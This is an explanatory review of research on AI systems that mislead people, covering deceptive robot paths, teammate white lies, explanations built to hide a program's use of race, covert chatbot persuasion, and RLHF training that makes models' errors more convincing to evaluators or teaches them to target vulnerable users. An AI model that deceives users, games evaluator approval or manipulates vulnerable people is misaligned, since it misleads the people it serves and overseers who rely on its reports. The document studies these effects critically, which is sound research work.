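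Luck may also have helped the mixture. The signal was false in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so a person who always believed it would have been wrong four times out of six. A fair draw was just as likely to produce two false signals in the last five rounds as three. With two, that person would have been wrong only three times, about as often as people were with the ambiguous motion. Dragan and colleagues expect the difference between these two strategies to disappear over many more rounds.

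Study 7 had only two goals, which made it easy to learn from the robot's constant exaggeration. A person who realises that the robot always signals the wrong goal knows that its real goal is the other one. With five goals, the same insight would rule out one and leave four. The study may therefore overstate how well feedback protects people in a building where a robot could be on many different errands.

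Study 7 also used fixed sequences, but a robot could instead respond to the observer's guesses. Cao and colleagues simulated a planner that adjusted its path after each guess but did not anticipate what the observer would learn. It fell behind because the observer had learned something new by the time the adjustment took effect. People may be easier to keep up with than this simulated observer, since some players in study 6 did not learn from being fooled.

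### More goals, warnings and supervision

*Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) later tested misleading routes across grids with obstacles. Its method finds the best misleading route overall. Dragan and colleagues' method improves a path in small steps, so it can get stuck on a path that no small change improves, even if a better one exists.

The first study had two goals and 320 participants, recruited online. Routes from the newer method led to wrong guesses about twice as often as those from the older method and ten times as often as the shortest route. These ratios deserve some caution because the significance tests printed for this study seem, from their degrees of freedom, to belong to the next one.

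In the second study, 240 participants named the most likely and second most likely of four goals. The new method did not differ significantly from the older one on first guesses, but it led more people to leave the true goal out of both guesses. Misleading motion can therefore work with more than two goals, and an observer who keeps a second possibility in mind may still miss the true goal.

Savas and colleagues also simulated a trip through Manhattan, using real data on traffic speeds. When the vehicle had to arrive within 40 minutes with a probability of at least 80 percent, it headed for a decoy first. When the limit was 30 minutes, it had no time for the detour and took a shortest route. So an observer who knows that a robot has little time has some reason to trust its path, just as the office manager can trust a path that would be too inefficient for a robot on another errand.

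In an experiment from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, 69 online participants had more trouble identifying the destination of deceptive agents than of honest ones, even though the researchers had told them that the moving agent might try to hide its destination. The maps showed three or five possible destinations. On maps with three, the destination of one kind of deceptive agent was no harder to identify than an honest agent's near the end of the path.

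The warned participants also misjudged honest agents. Early in an honest agent's path, they tended to think a false destination more likely than the true one. The researchers suspect that people assumed the agent was pretending. But their guesses after a quarter of the path were close to random, which could mean that the maps were hard to read. The experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't separate these explanations or show whether the warning prevented any errors. The participants earned four dollars for about twelve minutes' work, and the researchers point out that people might do better when a mistake has serious consequences.

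Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, in which 60 people supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm onto a different course at any time. For some people the arm moved directly, for others legibly, and for the rest it first moved towards holes other than its target. The type of motion had no significant effect on how well people predicted whether the robot would succeed.

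The robot's failure rate did affect how people corrected it. When it was set to fail in three quarters of its attempts, people missed 11 percent of the corrections it needed. When it was set to fail in only a quarter, they missed 3 percent but made more unnecessary corrections. Wang and colleagues had expected people to watch a competent robot less strictly. They suggest that people instead hold such a robot to a higher standard.

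With only ten people for each combination of motion and competence, the study could have missed a real effect of misleading motion. Timing may also explain the result. With the direct and the legible motions, people made their first correction when, on average, only 4 to 16 percent of the path was left, and the goal becomes clear by the end of even a misleading path. Dragan and colleagues chose when their participants had to guess, whereas these supervisors could wait. A false belief about the goal does little harm if the observer can correct the robot just before it arrives, but a manager who has to clear a corridor in advance cannot wait that long.

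### Misleading a teammate for the team's benefit

Chakraborti and Kambhampati surveyed online participants about whether they would accept such behaviour in three situations involving a search-and-rescue team. In the first, a team member falsely reports that an area has already been searched, so that a teammate will search elsewhere. The second is the false explanation about the blocked door. In the third, a team member without a key blocks a teammate's path, so that the teammate has to unlock a door that both can then use. This makes the teammate take a longer route, though nobody says anything false.

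In one group, 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate; in another, 50 judged a robot that misled a human; and in a third, 48 imagined misleading a robot. They rated on a five-point scale whether the behaviour was acceptable. Opinion in all three groups was split for and against, with relatively few people in between. Opinions were almost the same whether a human or a robot misled the human teammate. Approval was about ten percentage points higher when the teammate being misled was a robot.

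Ten percentage points is about five people in groups of this size, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference. The split into two camps is clearer because it appears in all three groups. Approval generally fell when participants heard that the teammate would probably find out, but participants remained fairly positive about misleading a robot. Some may have objected more to getting caught than to the deception.

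Survey participants also gave their views on the explanation that is true but does not reflect how the planner chose its route. Of those with a human teammate, only 15 percent objected to it and more than half approved. People seem to mind a false statement much more than a true one that gives the wrong idea of how a decision was made.

These are opinions about imagined cases, in which respondents are told that the deception helps the team. A real teammate would not know that, and might search the wrong rooms because the robot had misjudged the situation. The printed question about the blocked path is also whether it is fine to provide "untrue information", but that situation involves none, so it is unclear what people were approving. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a later survey in which 498 people each read about one of three robots. One told a woman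 with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would soon be home, another secretly filmed a visitor while cleaning, and a third falsely complained of pain. Acceptance depended on the kind of deception, so approval of a rescue robot's white lie is weak evidence that people would approve of hidden filming.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati contrast the rescue robot with the systems studied in much AI safety work, which pursue the wrong goal because people specified it badly or the system misunderstood it. The robot has the right goal, searching the building quickly, and misleads its teammate because that serves the goal. Engineers could build such behaviour on purpose with existing planning methods. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that people must decide what they will accept from machines, and that reformulating the algorithms will not settle this.

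One could reply that the robot's values are incomplete if they leave out honesty. The designers would then have specified the team's task correctly but omitted something its members care about, and they could add a penalty for misleading people. They would still have to decide how large to make the penalty, and the two groups in the survey would want very different amounts.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare the robot to a doctor who prescribes a placebo. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, so it stops working once they learn that doctors deceive them. Likewise, teammates who learned that a rescue robot tells white lies would have less reason to believe its next report, even a true one.

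## Experiments with explanations built to mislead

A robot's path can only suggest a goal, but an explanation in words can give a false reason or leave out the real one. To test how people respond, researchers have deliberately written misleading explanations and shown them to volunteers.

### Leaving out the objectionable reason

Lakkaraju and Bastani, who proved that an explanation can match a program's decisions perfectly and still hide what the program bases them on, also tested whether such an explanation would fool people with legal training. They studied bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. They showed 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones a program should use to predict who would flee or commit another crime. The students most wanted the program to ignore race and gender and to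 consider whether the defendant had been in jail before or had missed earlier court dates.

The researchers then built a program that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted it to use. The program was a short list of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some students and learn what they thought of it. The other students saw one of three explanations of it. Each of the 41 students said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

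| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so 9.1 percent is one student, and the difference between 70 and 88 percent is one or two. Even so, the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is too large to attribute to chance. The students' written reasons fit this pattern, since they were mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

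The researchers had warned the students beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations, not causes. A careful reader could have concluded that the program might be using race even though the rules on the page did not. Most students instead took the absence of race from the rules as a sign that the program ignored it. Grice's reader likewise draws a conclusion from what the letter of recommendation leaves out.

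Another six students could ask for more explanations, such as how the program treated defendants of different races, and only one of them would have deployed the program. Being able to ask may therefore protect people better than a general warning, but six students is a very small sample. The software also gave truthful answers. A company that had decided to keep race out of its explanation would have little reason to offer customers a tool that provides information about it.

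### Explanations fitted to the reader

Lakkaraju and Bastani had to ask people what they wanted to see, but *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) used a model to learn this from people's behaviour. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a text was biased or toxic. For each case, they saw an AI system's recommendation and scores that supposedly showed how much each fact or word had contributed to it.

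Li and Yin trained a small neural network on the choices of 272 people to predict what a person would decide after seeing a given case, recommendation and set of scores. Its predictions were right 65 to 79 percent of the time, depending on the task. Li and Yin then used the network to find scores that should push people towards a decision chosen in advance. The new scores had to support the AI system's recommendation overall but otherwise had nothing to do with how the system had reached it, and Li and Yin did not need access to the system to produce them.

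In one experiment, the altered scores were meant to steer people toward discriminatory decisions, such as overestimating men's incomes and underestimating women's, or expecting Black defendants to reoffend and white ones not to. Each group had between 59 and 92 people and saw either the altered scores or scores from one of two standard methods. All groups worked with recommendations from the same AI system.

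Li and Yin measured fairness by comparing how often people wrongly answered "yes" and how often they wrongly answered "no" for each group. With the altered scores, the gap in wrong "yes" answers was significantly wider for income and reoffending, and the gap in wrong "no" answers was wider for biased texts. The effect for toxic texts was only marginal (p < 0.1). Discrimination increased in three of the four tasks, but on only one of the two measures in each. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes people as "easily influenced".

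The same method could also help people. In another experiment, the target was an answer that statistically combined the AI system's recommendation with people's independent judgements. This combined answer was generally more accurate than either alone. People's accuracy rose significantly in three tasks, but not in judging toxic texts, where people with standard explanations already got more than 80 percent right.

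One model of the observer can be used to produce both helpful and harmful scores, just as the planners used one to produce both legible and deceptive robot paths. But a legible path helps the observer recognize the robot's real goal, whereas Li and Yin's helpful scores were no more faithful than their harmful ones. People who judged the defendant correctly because of the helpful scores still had a false belief about how the AI system worked.

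Participants rated the altered scores about as transparent, useful and understandable as the standard ones, whether the aim was good or bad. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. However, each participant saw only one kind of explanation, with nothing to compare it to, and participants were asked for general impressions, not whether anything looked odd. Some may have had suspicions they weren't asked about.

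### Reasoning skill and knowledge

In the bail study, careful reading could not have revealed the missing facts, but a false argument gives the reader more to examine. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 589 people each rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw a verdict from an AI system and could change their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by the language model GPT-3. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. The published results are about news headlines.

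A false verdict alone caused most of the shift in belief. By the paper's regression estimates, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. An experiment that compared deceptive explanations with no feedback at all would have overstated the effect of the explanation by including that of the verdict.

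Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it may be weak evidence of how convincing lies are. If people already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation can't shift their ratings as far.

#### Whether the argument holds together

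Some of GPT-3's reasons did not support its verdicts. An invented example is the false headline "Town bans bicycles". The reason "because the council voted last night to ban all bicycles" is *logically valid*, meaning that if it were true, the headline would have to be true too. The reason "because the town has had many bicycle accidents" is invalid, since a town can have accidents without banning bicycles.

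For false headlines, belief ratings were 0.35 points lower with invalid reasons than with valid ones (p = 0.02). This drop was about as large as the increase in belief that a false reason produced. For true headlines, the difference was not significant. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a sound-looking argument to be persuaded of something false, but almost any reason can make them doubt something true. The evidence is thin because the study used only 28 headlines, with one deceptive explanation each, and the valid and invalid reasons also differed in subject and wording.

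The researchers recommend teaching people to spot bad arguments. This would help with the explanation about bicycle accidents but not the one about the council vote, whose reasoning is valid even though the vote never happened. To reject that explanation, a reader needs to know something about the town. Anyone who writes a deceptive explanation carefully can make its reasoning valid, and language models in 2026 reason far better than GPT-3 did.

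General reasoning skill did not clearly protect people either. Participants took a three-question test of *cognitive reflection*, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer that people can avoid by stopping to think. Earlier research had linked high scores on such tests to recognising misinformation. Here the scores made no significant difference to how much deceptive feedback influenced people, whether or not the feedback included reasons. With so few questions, the test may have been too crude to detect a modest benefit.

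People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation (0.18 points, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues think overconfidence could be the cause. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI system's feedback, so a convincing false explanation may instead have made them feel that they understood the topic.

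#### When people can't check the answer

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed each of 205 participants 40 questions from subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics, with an AI system's answer and explanation for each. Thirty of the answers were wrong. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said whether it came mainly from the explanation, their own knowledge, their general attitude to AI or something else.

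| Main basis for the rating | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People said they relied on the explanation in about 65 percent of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases, the tiny difference in trust between right and wrong answers was not significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that knowledge makes people more sensitive to errors, and the gap in the lower row supports this. But almost all of that gap arises because people trusted right answers more when they relied on their own knowledge than when they relied on the explanation. They trusted wrong answers only slightly less.

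The overall averages combine questions with very different results. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and medicine (5.10, versus 4.76 for right answers) and in business. In mathematics, history and law, they trusted right answers about a point more. Misleading explanations generally kept more trust when they resembled sober expert advice than when they flattered the reader or appealed to emotion.

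Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree lowered their trust by nearly 0.6 points when the answer was wrong, compared with about 0.2 among those with less formal education. People aged 18 to 24 hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The oldest participants distinguished them most clearly, but there were few people in that group.

An important weakness of these figures is that trust was self-reported, and nobody had to act on an answer or lost anything by trusting a wrong one. An average of about 4.5 is also close to the middle of the scale, so many people may have been unsure. Across all the questions, people trusted wrong answers a little less than right ones, by about 0.37 points.

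The study also had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations created. It shows only that trust was similar for right and wrong answers when people said they had relied on the explanations. People who recognised an answer would often have said they relied on their own knowledge instead, so those who named the explanation would mostly have been people who couldn't check the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, avoided both problems by including a group without explanations and paying people for correct judgements. They found that one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, but they had only 25 people per condition.

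### What people learn from an assistant's mistakes

None of these participants learned afterwards which explanations had misled them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether students got such feedback. In three of their four experiments, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

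The table shows how many students ended up with the assistant's answer in the fifth discussion, excluding those whose assistant had been right half the time.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each discussion | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
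| One the student was right and very sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student was right and very sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had always been right (the difference between 38 and 48 percent was not significant). With feedback, people relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, but 61 percent of the unsure students still followed it.

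Jones and colleagues found that people's trust in an assistant was high from the start, and that they lost it when they learned of mistakes. The researchers had expected trust to build as the assistant proved itself. This is a problem when people consult an assistant on questions where the truth comes out late or never, because their trust then stays high.

Students who had received feedback could say fairly accurately how often the assistant had been wrong, but not why. They rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the wrong answers. Some players in the robot-arm game had also failed to recognise deliberate deception. People who mistake deception for honest error may still trust the system on other topics, even though the deception gives them reason to doubt it on every topic.

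#### When the truth has an advantage

The assistant persuaded far fewer people when they were already confident in a correct answer. Pooling the data from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims had almost no advantage over false ones when people were 50 percent confident in their own answer, but succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when people were 90 percent confident. Knowledge of the particular question seems to protect people, although general reasoning skill did not in the headline study.

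Some falsehoods were also hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day 10 size. The answer is day 9. When the assistant had to argue for day 5, it gave up and admitted the truth in 54 percent of conversations. Across all questions, GPT-4.5 abandoned its position in 3 percent of conversations in the first two experiments and 8 percent in the third. Its successor, GPT-5, never did so in 702 conversations in the fourth experiment, but the researchers had by then removed the most troublesome questions, including the one about sourdough.

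The assistant's arguments made a difference. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line hint with the assistant's answer, while others had a conversation with it. In the fifth round, 17 percent adopted the answer after a hint and 42 percent after a conversation. Students could notice weak reasoning during a conversation, but the assistant could also explain away their doubts, and on balance conversation made them more likely to accept a false answer.

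In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. Counting all five rounds, GPT-5 brought people to its assigned answer 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. In the final round, human advisers succeeded about twice as often with true claims as with false ones (65 and 33 percent). GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with true claims and 63 percent with false ones, a smaller difference that fell just short of significance. People may have learned from ordinary conversation that false claims tend to come with clumsy arguments. That clue is less useful when the speaker can argue well for anything.

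These results come from short conversations, most about a minute long. The participants had little reason to look harder for the truth, but they knew that the study involved some deception and that the adviser might be wrong. Real users would not usually have been warned.

### Covert and open persuasion in ordinary use

Jones and colleagues chose the questions and showed every participant the assistant's arguments. Outside an experiment, a system built to influence someone has to wait until the subject comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) designed a chatbot and let 3,160 American voters use it for whatever they liked. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. Then, for eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular payment from the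 government to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also estimated how many people would have changed sides in a vote on payments of $1,500 a month. The covert arguments moved support by 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

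The effect was weak partly because people seldom encountered the arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to influence never came across the topic. It would have reached even fewer if the researchers had not added economic news stories and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings.

The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for people who never received the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People who talked more about related subjects encountered more than twice as many covert arguments as those who talked about them least, but their views did not shift more. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the arguments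 were made openly.

Timing may also account for part of the difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the last covert argument could have been weeks old. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099, among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. But these people also differed from the rest in what they chose to discuss, so timing alone may not explain the larger effect.

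People who had received the covert arguments were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. The chatbot's purpose was far more obvious in the open conversation, which still changed many more minds. Knowing that someone is trying to persuade them therefore doesn't make people immune, just as it didn't make the judge immune in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example.

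This is good evidence against the idea that a company could easily shift political opinion by slipping arguments into everyday chats, but it is weaker evidence about misleading explanations. An opinion about basic income is not simply true or false, so the study measured steering but not whether anyone reached a false conclusion. The chatbot also had to bring up a subject that most people had not asked about, and the researchers had told it to be restrained.

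A smaller experiment on the same platform, run before the eight weeks began, was closer to how people read explanations. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable account and others a balanced one. A person who asks why a bank refused a loan has likewise already chosen the subject, and will probably read the whole answer. The favourable account shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

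## Experiments with ordinary explanations that mislead

In those experiments, somebody had set out to mislead or persuade people. Most explanations that people read come from systems whose developers want accurate explanations. These can still steer readers to false conclusions because of how developers train language models and ask them for reasons.

### Selection for approval

Many developers train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. Even raters who try hard to reward correct answers can only reward answers that look correct to them.

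Suppose that out of every 100 answers a model gives at the start, 50 are right, 40 are clumsy errors and 10 are convincing errors. Raters approve 80 percent of the right answers, 20 percent of the clumsy errors and 70 percent of the convincing errors. After each round of training, the model produces each kind of answer in proportion to its share of the approved answers. The table gives rounded figures.

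| | At first | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| Clumsy errors | 40% | 15% | 4% |
| Convincing errors | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| Share of errors that raters approve | 30% | 43% | 58% |

Training makes this model much more accurate. Raters also approve fewer errors, about 10 per hundred answers instead of 15. But they now approve more than half of the remaining errors, because training has mostly removed the clumsy ones. If the model could not get more answers right, training could raise its ratings only by making its errors more convincing.

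Nobody intends this steering, much as natural selection can favour a dog that bares its teeth but would never fight. The reporter that tells people whatever they would believe is the extreme case. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports Sharma and colleagues' finding that real raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

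### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes errors harder for people to catch. The researchers compared small language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

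The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced each output.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted outputs on questions that both versions got wrong.

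| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both versions on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs on the programming task.

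The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was clearly laid out and passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but it often failed an evaluator's first test.

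As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed all the tests. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. On the reading task, the reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument, and the arguments were generally unconvincing. The control supports the idea that rewarding approval made the errors persuasive, but it doesn't show what would happen if developers rewarded good arguments and could also check the answers.

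Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading behaviour that arises as a side effect of training.

### A disputed training setup

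Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the test's code and found serious problems. On the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only the start of the passage, and for 86 to 88 percent of questions this was not enough to identify the right answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check whether it did.

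The programming task had milder problems. The setup cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (pieces of words or code). Chandna and colleagues suggest this limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

They then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model, but supplied the whole passage, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result.

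Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier posting of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters with little time can't check long documents. That is a reasonable way to imitate a hurried rater, but it is a weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model that has to answer, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid this. Wen and colleagues argue that such cuts are common in training software and that companies with less computing power may still face the problem.

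The repeat did not include human evaluators, so nobody measured how convincing the model's errors were. Its 72 percent accuracy can't fill that gap, because accuracy and the persuasiveness of errors can rise together, as they do in the invented example. The original test is good evidence that people accept more errors when a model is trained to win approval from a judge that can't check its answers, but it gives little indication of how large the effect is when the model and the judge have the information they need.

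#### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. They distinguish ratings by paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues tried to imitate, from feedback by ordinary users, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

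This makes the behaviour hard to find by sampling. If 2 percent of conversations involve a vulnerable user, an auditor who reads 50 random ones has a 36 percent chance of seeing no such conversations. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what training can select for, but not how many real people would be misled.

### Judging answers with and without an explanation

A model's instructions can also make its explanation one-sided. Palod and colleagues gave a language model a science problem with a proposed answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Developers can give this instruction without intending to deceive.

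The problems came from a hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but probably could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a base payment plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

Five groups of 25 people saw different material. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the one-sided explanations, which came from a different model than the answers. The third saw the reasoning trace of the model that had answered, and the fourth saw a summary of that trace. The fifth saw arguments for and against each answer.

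| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap in points | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

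Palod and colleagues call the figure in the last column "false trust". They write that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with showing the answer alone, but in their own results the group without explanations had the highest false trust. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with little knowledge couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only the answer. If so, the explanations helped people tell the difference.

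Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't support the researchers' further conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanations somewhat better, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by only 3.8.

One-sided explanations can lead readers to accept more wrong answers and still lower false trust, because false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, 900 of them correctly, and people accept its answers at the rates in the table. With the answers alone, they would accept 544 right answers and 54 wrong ones. With one-sided explanations, they would accept 666 right answers and 58 wrong ones. Whether the number or the share of wrong answers matters more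 depends on the use. Accepting 4 more wrong answers to gain 122 right ones may be worthwhile for homework but not for drug doses, where a single accepted error can do great harm.

#### Arguments on both sides

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. Palod and colleagues say that only this format led people to both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did without an explanation. But the summaries also had both effects, to a smaller degree. Traces produced as large a gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers as the arguments for and against.

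Compared with one-sided explanations, the two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6. Part of the drop may be because the arguments made readers more cautious in general. In a published example, the answer is correct, and the arguments against it mostly list mistakes that someone might make in such a calculation, without showing that any were made. A reader who can't do the calculation learns little from such a list except that errors are possible.

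These differences are also small for the size of the study. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so even if all the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a difference of at least seven points between two groups about one time in three. The difference between two-sided arguments and no explanation was 7.3 points for wrong answers, and the main text reports no significance tests. The rise in acceptance of right answers with traces is harder to attribute to chance. The study gives some reason to try two-sided explanations, but it doesn't establish that they protect people.

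#### The feeling of having understood

Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided explanations but for only 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. The model that wrote the one-sided explanations had not produced the answers, so its accounts could not report how the other model had reached them. People thus found the less faithful account more informative. (How faithful traces are is a separate matter, but they at least came from the model that answered.)

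People accepted the answer 87 percent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 36 percent of the time when they didn't. Based on a calculation from the published figures, about 45 percent of the answers appear to have been wrong when people found the trace helpful, compared with 56 percent when they didn't. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a weak sign that the answer was right, but people relied on it heavily.

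Readers can also misjudge which steps of a reasoning trace influence later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces for simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted the removed sentence as an influence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

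Levy and colleagues show that readers can't predict how a trace would change without a given sentence. In one example, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model wrote about what to work out first instead of stating the length of a sprint. Either continuation could lead to the same total, so people may fail this test and still understand the arithmetic. The result matters most to someone who wants to know what influenced the model.

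### Missing steps and confident wording

Palod and colleagues measured whether people accepted the answers, but not whether they noticed flaws in the reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw a picture with a description of a social situation, and an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. The researchers left some explanations intact and put a single kind of flaw into the others, imitating flaws that occur in ordinary AI output.

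| Explanation | People who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No inserted flaw | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

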